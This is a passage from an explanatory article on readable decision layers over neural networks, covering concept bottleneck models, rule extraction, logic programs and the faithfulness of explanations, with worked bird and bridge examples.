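# Explainable decision layers over learned models: what lets people follow and check them

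## What an explainable decision layer is and what it is asked to do

An explainable decision layer is a readable component that sits on top of a machine-learning system and shows how a decision follows from what the system has detected. The system underneath, called the learned model, is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training on examples. People can't read a reason off those numbers, so the layer should be something they can read, such as a handful of if-then rules, a small tree of tests, a short weighted sum, or a set of arguments for and against.

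The network turns raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into named features that a person could also recognise, and the decision layer turns those features into a decision. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes a research tool that looks for Covid-19 in chest X-rays this way. Deep networks estimate the probability of various clinical findings, and a decision tree uses those estimates to reach a verdict. For one patient the verdict was "not Covid", and the explanation followed the path through the tree: low probability of air-space opacification (cloudy patches where the lung should hold air), high probability of an enlarged heart, and low probabilities of emphysema, collapsed lung and fibrosis. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation left out an opacification in the right upper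 lobe that was consistent with Covid. The objection concerned the network's estimate for opacification, the first item in the explanation, and the radiologist could find it without knowing anything about neural networks. A single network that went straight from pixels to verdict predicted about as well in the original study, but it would have given the radiologist only the verdict to check.

### Concepts, predicates, rules and trees

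A concept, in this setting, is a named feature that a person can recognise and that engineers train the network to detect: "enlarged heart", or "striped chest" in a program that identifies birds. A predicate is the symbol that stands for such a feature, or for a relation between things, and it is true or false of particular cases. A rule states that a conclusion holds whenever certain conditions hold. A logic program is a collection of rules and facts from which a computer can derive further facts. One of its rules might be:

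`grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).`

The sign in the middle means "if" and the comma means "and", so X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z who is a parent of Y. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) gave people a program with this structure in which the two relations were named p and p1, and asked what followed from it. The logic is the same, but the reader has to do much more work. In their experiments, anonymous symbols like these affected how well people understood a program, in addition to the effect of its complexity.

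A decision tree is a series of tests in which each result leads either to another test or to a decision. In the early 1980s, the Edinburgh researchers Tim Niblett and Alen Shapiro used a learning program to produce one for the chess ending of king and pawn against king. It has six tests in a row. If White can promote the pawn without moving the king, whatever Black does, Black has lost; if not, the next test applies; if all six fail, the game is a draw. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, point out that a decision tree is logically equivalent to a conditional expression in a programming language, so people can also write each path through the tree as a rule.

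This notation does not guarantee that a reader will understand it. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) describes the representations in a symbolic system as "human-understandable by construction". A counterexample appears in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), which describes NeSyFOLD, a framework that extracts rules from image networks. One of its raw rules classifies a picture as a kitchen if kernel 54 is active and kernel 3 is not. Kernels are small pattern detectors inside the network, and their numbers don't tell a reader what they detect. The rule becomes readable only after a further step, which compares the area where each kernel is active with the areas that known objects occupy and names the kernel after the best match. With these names, a rule can classify a picture as a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no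 sink. However, the best match can still be poor, and the name "bed" doesn't show how close the match was.

### The human window

The question of which programs people can follow is older than today's networks. Donald Michie, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, used the phrase "the human window" in the subtitle of *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1982). Michie and Johnston (1984) explained the idea to general readers in *The Creative Computer*, which starts from a chess program that nobody could understand, including the man who wrote it.

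Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed the best move for each of the about four million positions in the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook, and stored the moves in a table. With good play, the side with the queen nearly always wins. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen's side against the table and could not win in many attempts. The table's moves repeatedly separated the king from the rook, which chess players learn never to do, yet the defence held. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy, but the only explanation available for a move was that it was in the table.

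A program of the opposite design stores almost nothing and searches ahead through the possible continuations. It can print the entire search as its justification, but this may run to a million positions, which no one can take in either. Michie and Johnston compare this to the control room at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant during the 1979 accident. Between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and in their view so much information led the operators to make more mistakes.

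The human window is the narrow band between these extremes, where a person could manage both the memory and the processing that a program requires. Michie and Johnston estimated that a person can hold about seven items in short-term memory and make about 18 mental discriminations a second, though they thought these figures could be off by 50 per cent. A program within these limits can still be powerful. Ivan Bratko, a computer scientist and strong chess player, came up with six rules for winning with king and rook against a bare king. They begin with a check for stalemate and for a rook left open to capture. The player then mates in two moves if possible, otherwise shrinks the area in which the rook confines the enemy king, otherwise brings their own king closer, and so on. Michie and Johnston judged that a child could learn these rules and play the ending as well as a master.

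van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, worked out where such programs lie. For Thompson's ending they describe four designs. Two are the extremes, the pure table and the pure search. Between them come rules that pair a whole class of positions with a move, and rules that pair a class of positions with an intermediate goal, which a short search then reaches. Both of the in-between designs depend on concepts, because somebody, or some learning program, has to find what the positions in a class have in common.

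Michie and Johnston thought that designers must sacrifice some performance to stay inside the window, and that this was worthwhile because machines, unlike people, get cheaper. van Emden and Vellino are more optimistic about chess endings. They argue that each extreme uses a vast amount of one resource to save a little of the other, so the designs in between should also be the cheapest to run. Their argument assumes an idealised market in computers, and they concede that even the cheapest real machine can handle the in-between designs. It also benefits from the complete set of right answers that a chess ending provides for compression. X-rays have no such set, so experiments have to establish how much performance is lost by making a system for them readable.

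Michie and Johnston wrote that a black box does no harm in tasks of low or medium complexity. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), on systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, likewise treats explanation as optional where people already trust the model. A black box is a problem when a person has to answer for the outcome. Michie and Johnston mention a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that had no way of explaining its conclusions. Although it could save lives, doctors kept using it only under pressure from their superiors.

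They also insisted that a friendly display does not fix an unreadable program, because the trouble lies in how the program solves the problem. The field is still divided on this point. In some systems the readable layer is a deciding layer, whose own computation produces the decision. In others it is an imitating layer, or surrogate, fitted afterwards to copy a network that still makes the decisions.

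### Weak, strong and ultra-strong learning

In 1988 Michie turned the idea into three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in symbols. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach its hypothesis to people, who must then perform better than they would after studying the same data alone.

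*Learning to Play* (2026) gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an example of weak learning, along with most of modern machine learning. "Weak" means only that the program is not required to communicate what it has learned, not that it plays badly.

Michie and Johnston's book describes a good early example of learning that meets the strong criterion. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky wanted a program to diagnose soybean diseases in Illinois. They first spent forty-five hours getting diagnostic rules from a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen. Then they had a learning program find its own rules from 307 diseased plants, each described by thirty-five visible or easily known characteristics and an expert's diagnosis. On 376 new cases, the program's rules were right 374 times, while Jacobsen's rules were right 83 per cent of the time. The program's rules went into use. They met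 Michie's later standard for strong learning because they referred to features such as leaf spots and stem cankers, so a pathologist could read and dispute them. The strong criterion does not require that reading the rules make pathologists better at diagnosis.

The ultra-strong criterion requires a program to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would from the examples alone. For thirty years nobody documented an attempt to meet it. Muggleton and colleagues made one in 2018, with a program that learns logical rules from examples. Their participants could not work out a certain relational concept from the examples, but applied it correctly once they had the program's definition. But Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that machine-learned rules outside a certain range of complexity, which they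 called the "cognitive window", left people performing worse than learners who had no help. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) examined explanations written by language models and found that they were not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy, which is a way of choosing what to find out next.

Accounts of Michie's strong criterion differ. Muggleton and colleagues treat symbolic form as enough. Baskar and colleagues read Michie as requiring a form that people can comprehend, and as assuming that this form would be symbolic. The kitchen rule, with its numbered kernels, meets the criterion on the first reading but not on the second. Putting a decision layer in symbolic form therefore doesn't show that anyone can use it.

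### The duality principle

In 1996 Michie and Stephen Muggleton proposed a design for software in general that closely resembles the modern two-part arrangement. In *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, they called for two connected levels in any program that deals with people. The lower, procedural level does the fast and exact computation. The upper, declarative level holds knowledge as logical statements that people can question and correct while the program runs. Being able to do this while the program runs distinguishes the upper level from an ordinary software specification, which states what a program should do and has largely served its purpose once the program works.

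Muggleton and Michie's example is an electronic diary. A user has a meeting every Thursday at four, except on public holidays and on a child's birthday. The diaries of the time could repeat an entry but could not represent the exceptions. In their version, the user marks a few dates that have the meeting and a few that don't, a learning program guesses the rule, and the diary translates it into plain language for the user to approve. Ordinary code still handles the calendar arithmetic and the screen.

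Muggleton and Michie addressed this proposal to British Telecom and had no trial of such a diary to report. Their evidence was historical. Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American CYC project had both tried to build huge stores of readable knowledge by hand, and Muggleton and Michie blamed the disappointing results largely on the lack of machine learning. Machine learning is now abundant, but readable knowledge is scarce.

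With a modern network, the lower level also supplies estimates rather than exact facts. "Thursday" in the diary is exact, but "opacification" in the X-ray tool is estimated by a network that may have learned something slightly different from what radiologists mean by the word. Muggleton and Michie called an interaction intelligible if the machine's concept descriptions remain logically equivalent to some of the user's own concepts. On a strict reading, the disputed X-ray fails this test because the radiologist saw opacification where the network gave it a low probability. Baskar and colleagues count the same exchange as a success because the radiologist could refute the explanation, which requires making sense of it. Both verdicts are reasonable, since the first concerns whether the machine's concepts match the user's and the second concerns whether the user understands the explanation well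 enough to find fault with it.

### Four demands on the human side and one on the machine's

Disagreements like that one are easier to handle once we separate the demands on a layer. Its symbols should mean what readers take them to mean, it should be small enough to hold in mind, its reasoning should take a familiar form, and people should be able to check the information it gives them. Together these make up cognitive compatibility, the fit between a representation and human concepts, memory and habits of thought. (Muggleton and Michie used the phrase in passing in 1996.) Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the system reached its decision, is a different sort of demand because it doesn't depend on what the reader makes of the explanation.

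*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* says that neurosymbolic models are typically interpretable when their complexity is bounded and their neural and symbolic parts agree in meaning. An invented example suggests why these two conditions are not enough. Suppose a city photographs its bridges, a network detects defects in the photographs, and a layer decides when to send an engineer. The layer's only rule is to send an engineer if there is a crack and there is rust.

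Suppose a network labels rust and cracks in photographs of bridges, and a rule sends engineers to any bridge with both labels. The rule is short and its terms are familiar. But suppose also that most of the training photographs of rust were taken on rainy days, and the network has learned to label wet brown concrete as rust. After a storm, the rule sends engineers to structurally sound bridges with hairline cracks. The rule describes the symbolic step faithfully, since it does make the decision, but the word "rust" misleads readers about what the network has detected.

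Suppose the city repairs the detector and trains the network on sixty defects, all of which inspectors recognise at once, and ends up with nine hundred rules. Each decision comes from a single rule, so an inspector can compare that rule with the photograph and see within a minute whether it applies. But nobody can predict what the system will do with next year's bridges, or notice that rule 212 undercuts rule 640.

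Cutting the rules back to one does not help if it is the wrong kind of rule. For example, a rule might send an engineer to a bridge if an odd number of four defects are present (a crack, rust, exposed steel and standing water). This is easy to understand and apply, but a bridge with only a crack gets a visit, while a bridge with a crack and rust does not. Inspectors think of defects as adding up, so they would find the rule unintuitive and would not know how to fix it.

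Checking can fail even when the rule is clear and the network is reliable. Suppose a city's rule is to send an engineer if there is water inside a joint. The network detects the water reliably from a radar scan, but the city deletes each scan after processing it. Every inspector understands the explanation perfectly but has nothing to compare it with. Rewording the rule would not help, because the fault lies in the city's record-keeping.

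An explanation can meet all four human demands and still be unfaithful. Suppose the city's network decides by itself, and an analyst later fits the crack-and-rust rule to its decisions. The two agree on 97 photographs in 100, a share called the rule's fidelity. The rule is also plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. But the network actually responds to yellow paint, which inspectors spray on bridges they already suspect, most of them cracked and rusty. The rule uses words correctly, fits on one line, follows ordinary engineering sense, and holds up when anyone checks it against the photographs. Yet when the inspectors switch to blue paint, the network stops sending engineers to bridges that the rule would still send them to.

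Thompson's table is a real example of the reverse failure. It was an entirely faithful account of how his program chose its moves, because the program did nothing but look them up in the table. Yet Berliner and Day could have read every line and still not known how to win.

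## How a symbolic layer is built: layers that decide and layers that imitate

The crack-and-rust rule failed when the inspectors changed their paint because an analyst had fitted it to imitate a network that still made the decisions. Engineers can rule out this kind of failure by having the readable part make the decision. The most direct way to do this is to force everything the network has learned about a case through a short list of named concepts.

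### The concept bottleneck model

Early models of this kind fell out of favor because ordinary neural networks predicted better. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple method for converting a modern network into such a model.

Call the input x, for example the pixels of a knee X-ray. An encoder g converts x into k numbers, one for each concept, such as "bone spurs" or "joint space narrowing". A predictor f then computes the decision y, here the severity of arthritis, from those numbers:

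y = f(g(x))

The predictor never receives the image, so the image can influence the decision only through the k concept values. To build such a model, engineers take an ordinary network, resize one layer to k units, and penalise each unit during training when its value differs from a person's label for its concept. People therefore have to label the concepts in the training images, but not in new images.

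There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images, f learns to predict the decision from the labels people gave, and the two parts first meet when the model is in use. In sequential training, g comes first and f then learns from g's estimates, so f can adjust to g's usual mistakes. In joint training both learn at once, by minimising a single total:

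(error in the decision) + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts)

The engineers choose λ. With λ close to zero, the model is an ordinary network, and training does almost nothing to make it match the concepts. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

Koh and colleagues compared the three on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour.

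| Model | X-rays: root mean square error on a 0–3 severity scale | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where radiologists use the same concepts to assign the severity grade. A sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between two and seven percentage points. The drop was smallest under joint training, which can adjust the concepts to help identify the species.

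The bottleneck also made the bird models rely less on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50 per cent.

A bottleneck doesn't guarantee that f is readable. For the birds, f was a weighted sum of the attributes for each species, which a person could inspect given enough time. For the X-rays, it was a small three-layer neural network, so a radiologist could read the ten concept values but not how the network combined them. When Koh and colleagues replaced that network with a weighted sum, accuracy stayed about the same, but correcting the concepts helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

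### A worked example: the Savannah sparrow

An invented example has an f that anyone can compute by hand. A network looks at photographs of birds and detects two concepts, "striped chest" and "warm-coloured chest". The decision layer computes

score = 2 × (striped chest) − 1.5 × (warm-coloured chest) − 0.5

and identifies the bird as a Savannah sparrow if the score is above zero. If each concept can only be 1 for yes or 0 for no, there are four possible birds:

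| Striped chest | Warm-coloured chest | Score | Savannah sparrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Only a bird with a striped chest that isn't warm-coloured gets through. The weighted sum is therefore the same as a rule:

`savannah_sparrow(X) :- striped_chest(X), not warm_chest(X).`

Suppose the photograph is blurred and the network misses the stripes on a real Savannah sparrow. Both concepts are 0, the score is −0.5, and the layer rejects the bird. A birdwatcher who can see the stripes changes "striped chest" to 1, so the layer recomputes the score as 1.5 and accepts the bird. This correction is called an intervention, and the birdwatcher can make it by recognizing stripes, without knowing the species.

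The sum is guaranteed to match the rule only if each concept is yes or no, and most encoders produce values in between. If "striped chest" is 1 and "warm-coloured chest" is 0.9, the score is 2 − 1.35 − 0.5 = 0.15, so the layer accepts the bird even though the network gives a 90 per cent probability that its chest is warm-coloured. The rule would reject it. In-between values also allow leakage, where a concept's number carries information beyond what its name describes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) suggests that leakage is likely in jointly trained models.

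### What a correction does

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing the encoder's estimates with the labels in the dataset. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent models did slightly worse than the others before any correction, but did best once all ten concepts were correct, because their predictor had learned from correct labels. One jointly trained model, with λ set very low, got slightly worse when given the correct values, because its predictor had learned from concept values that no longer matched what the labels meant.

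In the bird experiments, the predictor in the sequential and joint models takes raw scores that can be any size, so it isn't obvious what number should represent a birdwatcher's "yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for yes and the 5th for no. When the joint model passed probabilities rather than raw scores to its predictor, corrections became more effective, but the model's error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

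An intervention changes the model's estimate of a concept, not the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the value for swelling can still improve the prediction, because the model uses swelling as evidence.

Engineers who worry that their list of concepts is incomplete can also give the predictor the image as input, but this weakens interventions. If the sparrow model had such a side channel, the birdwatcher could set "striped chest" to 1 and the predictor could still use the blurred photograph, in which it detects no stripes.

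In more recent experiments, the effect of corrections depended heavily on the list of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested several kinds of concept model on an artificial task about robots. Corrections made most of them more accurate when the concepts were well chosen, but could make them less accurate when an automated method had produced the list. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models restricted to yes/no concepts started out much less accurate than the paper's own models and improved slowly over the first few corrections, though they did well once most concepts were correct.

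The bottleneck can also be text. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a classifier reads only a caption of the image. For the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, adding one concept to each caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points, for example from 60.6 to 72.8 per cent on flower photographs. But the added concept always came from the correct class, so choosing it required knowing the answer. The result shows that the classifier responds to its caption, which a deciding layer must do, but a user who doesn't know the flower might not improve accuracy as much. Simulated corrections generally provide little evidence about real users, although *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) found that people intervened less often when the model already had its concepts right.

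### Layers that select a few concepts and yield a formula

A weighted sum over 112 concepts is much harder to read than a sum over two. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) introduces a layer that learns to ignore most concepts and produces a logical formula over the rest.

Each class, such as each bird species, has its own copy of the layer. The layer first measures how heavily the class relies on concept j by adding up the absolute sizes of the weights that leave it. Call this total γⱼ. The layer then converts the totals into shares that add up to 1:

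αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ)

The engineers set τ, and a low τ gives nearly everything to the leading concept. Next, the layer divides every share by the largest one and multiplies each concept's value by the result. The leading concept keeps its full value, while the value of a concept with a tiny share falls to nearly zero. An ordinary neural network then uses these scaled values to make the decision.

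Training adds a penalty proportional to the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ. Entropy is lowest when one concept has the entire share and highest when all concepts have equal shares. The penalty therefore pushes the network to identify each class from as few concepts as possible without making many more mistakes.

To get a formula, Barbiero and colleagues keep the concepts whose rescaled share is at least one half and run a set of examples through the network. They round every concept value and every output to yes or no, which gives a table with one row per example. Each row with the output "yes" becomes a conjunction, such as "striped and not warm". They join these with "or", starting with the ones that cover the most examples and stopping when adding another no longer improves the formula's accuracy on validation data. Standard methods can then shorten the result, for example from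 "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" to "nose".

In the sparrow example, rounding can erase a difference that the layer uses to decide. Suppose one bird has values of 1 for stripes and 0.6 for warm colouring, and another has 0.9 and 0.95. The first scores 0.6 and the second −0.125, so the layer accepts the first and rejects the second. After rounding, both birds are striped and warm-coloured, so no formula that uses only those two concepts can separate them. Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting a concept into finer ones when this happens, which solves the problem but requires a larger vocabulary.

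They tested the layer on four tasks: predicting whether patients survive intensive care, telling electoral democracies from other states, telling odd digits from even ones, and identifying birds. The last column of the table gives the formulas' fidelity to the network on unseen cases.

| Task | Entropy-based network: accuracy | Decision tree: accuracy | Ordinary network: accuracy | Formulas: fidelity |
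|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 79.1% | 77.5% | 77.8% | 79.1% |
| Democracies | 94.5% | 85.6% | 94.5% | 90.9% |
| Odd or even digits | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Birds | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.1% | 99.9% |

The network is about as accurate as an unconstrained one. The comparison with trees is less informative, because Barbiero and colleagues limited the height of the trees to keep their rules at a similar length. They also used a different encoder and 312 bird attributes, so these figures can't be compared with Koh's. They plotted the length of the formulas against their error, and assumed that a layperson could handle at most about nine terms.

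On the digits, the method recovered the correct definition, that a number is odd if it is exactly one of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. On the intensive care patients, however, the formulas gave a different answer from the network in roughly one case in five. The formulas also changed when Barbiero and colleagues retrained the network on different parts of the data. Their measure of how consistently the same concepts reappeared was 100 per cent for the digits but only 36 per cent for the birds and 29 per cent for intensive care. A doctor who had studied a formula might therefore find that it used different concepts after the network was retrained.

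### Rules extracted from a finished network

Often the network already exists and wasn't trained with explanation in mind. Researchers have tried to extract rules from such networks since at least the 1990s. *From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, 2026) repeats a 1998 classification of the methods into three types. Decompositional methods work from the weights and activations inside the network. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit a tree or a set of rules to its recorded inputs and outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

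The decompositional approach is still in use. Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, trace an input's activations from layer to layer, turn the trace into a path in a decision tree, and combine the paths from many inputs. They point out that further training of the network can make the tree out of date. NeSyFOLD, which produced the kitchen rule with its numbered kernels, also works from the network's internals. Its rules state a default and then list exceptions. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, training the network so that only a few kernels respond strongly to each class often shrinks these rule sets by more than 60 per cent, with no loss of accuracy or fidelity.

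*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) presents a recent pedagogical method that starts with a trained network and 100 random rule sets. Each rule compares features of a patient, such as age, with thresholds or with each other, and proposes a weighted diagnosis. If several rules apply, the rule set gives the diagnosis with the highest total weight. If none applies, a default rule gives the most common diagnosis. Over 200 generations, the program combines and mutates the rule sets, favouring those that agree most often with the network. It does not use the correct diagnoses at this stage. In a second version, the program also favours rule sets with fewer conditions.

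Kodavanti and colleagues tried this on three medical datasets. The table shows results for networks trained on the middle 90 per cent of the data, which excludes patients with extreme values.

| Dataset | Network: accuracy | Rules selected for agreement: accuracy (conditions) | Rules selected for agreement and brevity: accuracy (conditions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.9% | 93.8% (73) | 96.1% (1.9) |
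| Heart disease | 88.0% | 87.6% (75) | 86.8% (6.5) |
| Diabetes | 72.6% | 71.2% (101) | 71.6% (13.9) |

Removing nearly all the conditions barely reduced performance, and it improved performance on two of the datasets. Kodavanti and colleagues think the long rule sets had fitted noise.

The network may not have been needed. When Kodavanti and colleagues evolved equally brief rules directly from the patients' recorded diagnoses, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each dataset. Copying a network makes more sense when its training data are no longer available. For that case, they generated random patients and used the network to diagnose them. The resulting rules were less accurate, at 88.3 per cent on breast cancer instead of 93.8, partly because they copied the network's behaviour in regions where its training data included few real patients.

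The rules also did better than the network on many of the patients with extreme values. In one breast cancer test, the network was right for 75.9 per cent of these patients and the short rules for 92.5 per cent. This makes the rules more useful for diagnosis but a poorer explanation of the network, since the two must have disagreed on at least 16 per cent of the patients. Kodavanti and colleagues selected the rules for agreement with the network, but they report only how often each was right, not the rules' fidelity to the network on new patients.

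A rule set's accuracy doesn't show its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the network it imitates. Alsowail and colleagues trained a network to tell malignant from benign breast tumours, fitted a decision tree to its outputs, and turned the tree into 14 rules. The network was right 94 per cent of the time and the rules 89 per cent. They then removed rules singly and in small groups. Without the most important rule, accuracy fell to 36 per cent, but some removals improved it. They ranked the rules by their Shapley values, which measure a rule's average contribution across all combinations with the others, and kept the top four. These were right 92 per cent of the time. A network with 6 per cent errors and a rule set with 8 per cent errors might disagree on as few as 2 per cent of tumours or as many as 14 per cent, depending on how many errors they share. Alsowail and colleagues define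 fidelity but report no value for it.

On a harder diabetes dataset, their network reached 77 per cent accuracy, the full set of 31 rules 72 per cent, and a selection of eight rules 73 per cent. Other recent extraction methods show similar gaps. The rules from *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) were 92.6 to 94 per cent accurate, against more than 95 per cent for the networks. *Bern2Edge* (2026) does report fidelity, at 91.8 per cent in one comparison, and elsewhere reports sets of 24 to 46 rules. Some of its accuracy figures count only the cases that at least one rule covers. On that measure, a rule set can look more accurate than its network if no rule covers the difficult cases.

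### Logic programs that take a network's outputs as facts

Engineers can also write or learn the rules as a logic program and let a network supply the facts. DeepProbLog (2018) and NeurASP (2020) work this way, and their programs treat the network's outputs as probabilities. Suppose the bird network gives a 0.7 chance of a striped chest and a 0.4 chance of a warm-coloured one. If the two are independent, the sparrow rule gives a probability of 0.7 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.42 that the bird is a Savannah sparrow. Such calculations can become very slow in large programs, which Alsowail and colleagues name as the weakness of DeepProbLog.

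In those systems a person has to supply the rules. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) lets that person leave parts of a rule open. Someone who knows that stripes matter, but not whether the colour should be warm, could write "striped and [warm, not warm]", where the brackets mean "choose one of these". Each option has a weight, and training adjusts the weights to select one option.

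Training requires logic that works with values between 0 and 1, and this is usually why the formula and the trained model give different answers. If "and" means multiplication, the bird above gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which rounds to no. But if the two concepts are rounded first, the bird is "striped, not warm" and the result is yes. Bizzaro and Daniele avoid this by using Gödel logic, where "and" takes the smaller value, "or" takes the larger, and "not x" is 1 − x. The bird now gets the smaller of 0.7 and 0.6, which rounds to yes. For any formula in this logic, rounding the inputs gives the same answer as rounding the result, as long as no value is exactly 0.5. The extracted formula therefore makes the same decisions as the trained layer, so its fidelity doesn't need to be measured.

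An artificial task about wildfires illustrates the method, using 2,048 simulated aerial images and seven yes/no facts about weather and location. A fire risk required fuel (forest, or dry vegetation with wind), dryness (low humidity, or high temperatures without rain) and a trigger (lightning, power lines or a site that isn't isolated). The network had to detect forest and dry vegetation in the images without labels for either, and was told only whether its final verdict on fire risk was right. Given the complete rule, it learned both concepts with high accuracy. It did less well when parts of the rule were missing and it had to choose among candidates. A known rule can replace the concept labels that a bottleneck model needs, provided the rule is correct.

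Bizzaro and Daniele also had the method learn tic-tac-toe from pictures. Each square contained a handwritten 0, 1 or 2, standing for X, O and blank, and the only label was whether X had won. The network had three unnamed outputs per square, which the researchers named after training by checking which digits activated each one. One version of the method found the exact rule, with its eight winning lines, in 4 of 30 runs.

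The method had to learn all the rules from scratch on twelve datasets without images. Its average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.85, compared with 0.89 for ordinary networks and 0.82 for decision trees. It did poorly when there were many possible answers. On a dataset where the possible answers were 26 letters, it scored 0.77, against 0.93 for the network.

*Neural Reasoning Networks* (Carrow, Erwin and colleagues, 2025) builds the whole network from units that compute a weighted "and" or "or". To explain a decision, a program drops the "or" branches that were false in that case and merges overlapping conditions, so that "above 3 and above 5" becomes "above 5". It then prints the remaining conditions, all true of the case, as a single list in plain language. Across 22 datasets, the networks predicted about as well as leading methods based on large collections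 of decision trees.

A language model can supply the facts for a logic program too. Given the invented field note "small brown bird, streaked below", it might produce the fact `striped_chest(b1)`, and the program would apply the sparrow rule and conclude that b1 is a Savannah sparrow. The rule also requires that the chest not be warm-coloured, which the note doesn't mention. In a logic program, "not" normally means "not known to be true", so the program assumes the chest isn't warm-coloured. The conclusion follows from the facts, but a reader has to go back to the note to see that it didn't mention the chest's colour.

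Language models can also write the rules. In *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026), GPT-4o wrote logical rules for answering questions about pictures. Many of the programs contained rules that did not affect the answers. In one example, removing those rules kept accuracy at 100 per cent on the questions used to produce the rules, and left less for a person to read.

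### Which of these layers decide

Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies that combine deep learning with symbolic explanation. They count a method as extraction if it leaves the network unchanged and returns a readable approximation of it, and as a hybrid if symbolic reasoning is part of the prediction. Of these studies, 79 were about extraction, 123 were about hybrids, and 71 used symbolic knowledge to guide training. Since 2020, research has shifted away from extraction and towards building symbols into the model.

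One test of whether a layer decides is to change it and see whether the decision changes. In the sparrow model, changing the weight on warm colouring from −1.5 to −1 makes the layer accept birds with both features, so the weighted sum is a deciding layer. Bottleneck models in general also pass when their concept values are changed. But where the predictor is a neural network, as in the X-ray model, the part that decides isn't readable. Logic programs that take neural outputs as facts are deciding layers, and so are the networks of Bizzaro and Daniele and of Carrow and colleagues.

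The entropy-based layer is harder to classify. Barbiero and colleagues call it explainable by design because training shapes the network to rely on a few concepts. The selection of concepts affects the network's decisions, but deleting half of the formula wouldn't change them. The formula is therefore an imitating layer, though this network is unusually easy to imitate.

Rules extracted from a trained network imitate it while the network still makes the decisions. They become a deciding layer if they replace the network. Alsowail and colleagues do this by compiling their rules into a new network that can make only the predictions the rules allow. The rules then no longer need to match the old network, so they should be judged mainly on their accuracy.

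*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) describes FLUENT, a system that shows a rule beside the output of an image classifier but always keeps the classifier's label, even when labels based on the rules would be more accurate. This was sensible for real photographs of bees, where the rule-based labels were less accurate for every classifier tested. But on artificial images, one weak classifier was right 39 per cent of the time, while the labels implied by the rules were right 85.3 per cent of the time. So on at least 46 per cent of those images, the displayed rule implied a different label from the one the system gave.

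## Faithfulness: what the explanation has to be true to

When FLUENT shows a rule that implies one label but the classifier gives another, anyone who works through the rule can see the mismatch. Most failures of faithfulness are harder to notice. Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

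It is also unclear what an explanation of a network with a readable layer has to be faithful to. The explanation might be faithful only to the decision, meaning that it leads to the same answer as the system. It might also be faithful to the computation inside the layer, or to the whole computation from the pixels to the answer.

### Agreement with the decision, and what a fidelity figure can hide

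Fidelity measures only whether the explanation's decisions match the network's, which is why the crack-and-rust rule could score so well while the network was responding to yellow paint. It can mislead even as a measure of agreement, because it counts every disagreement equally.

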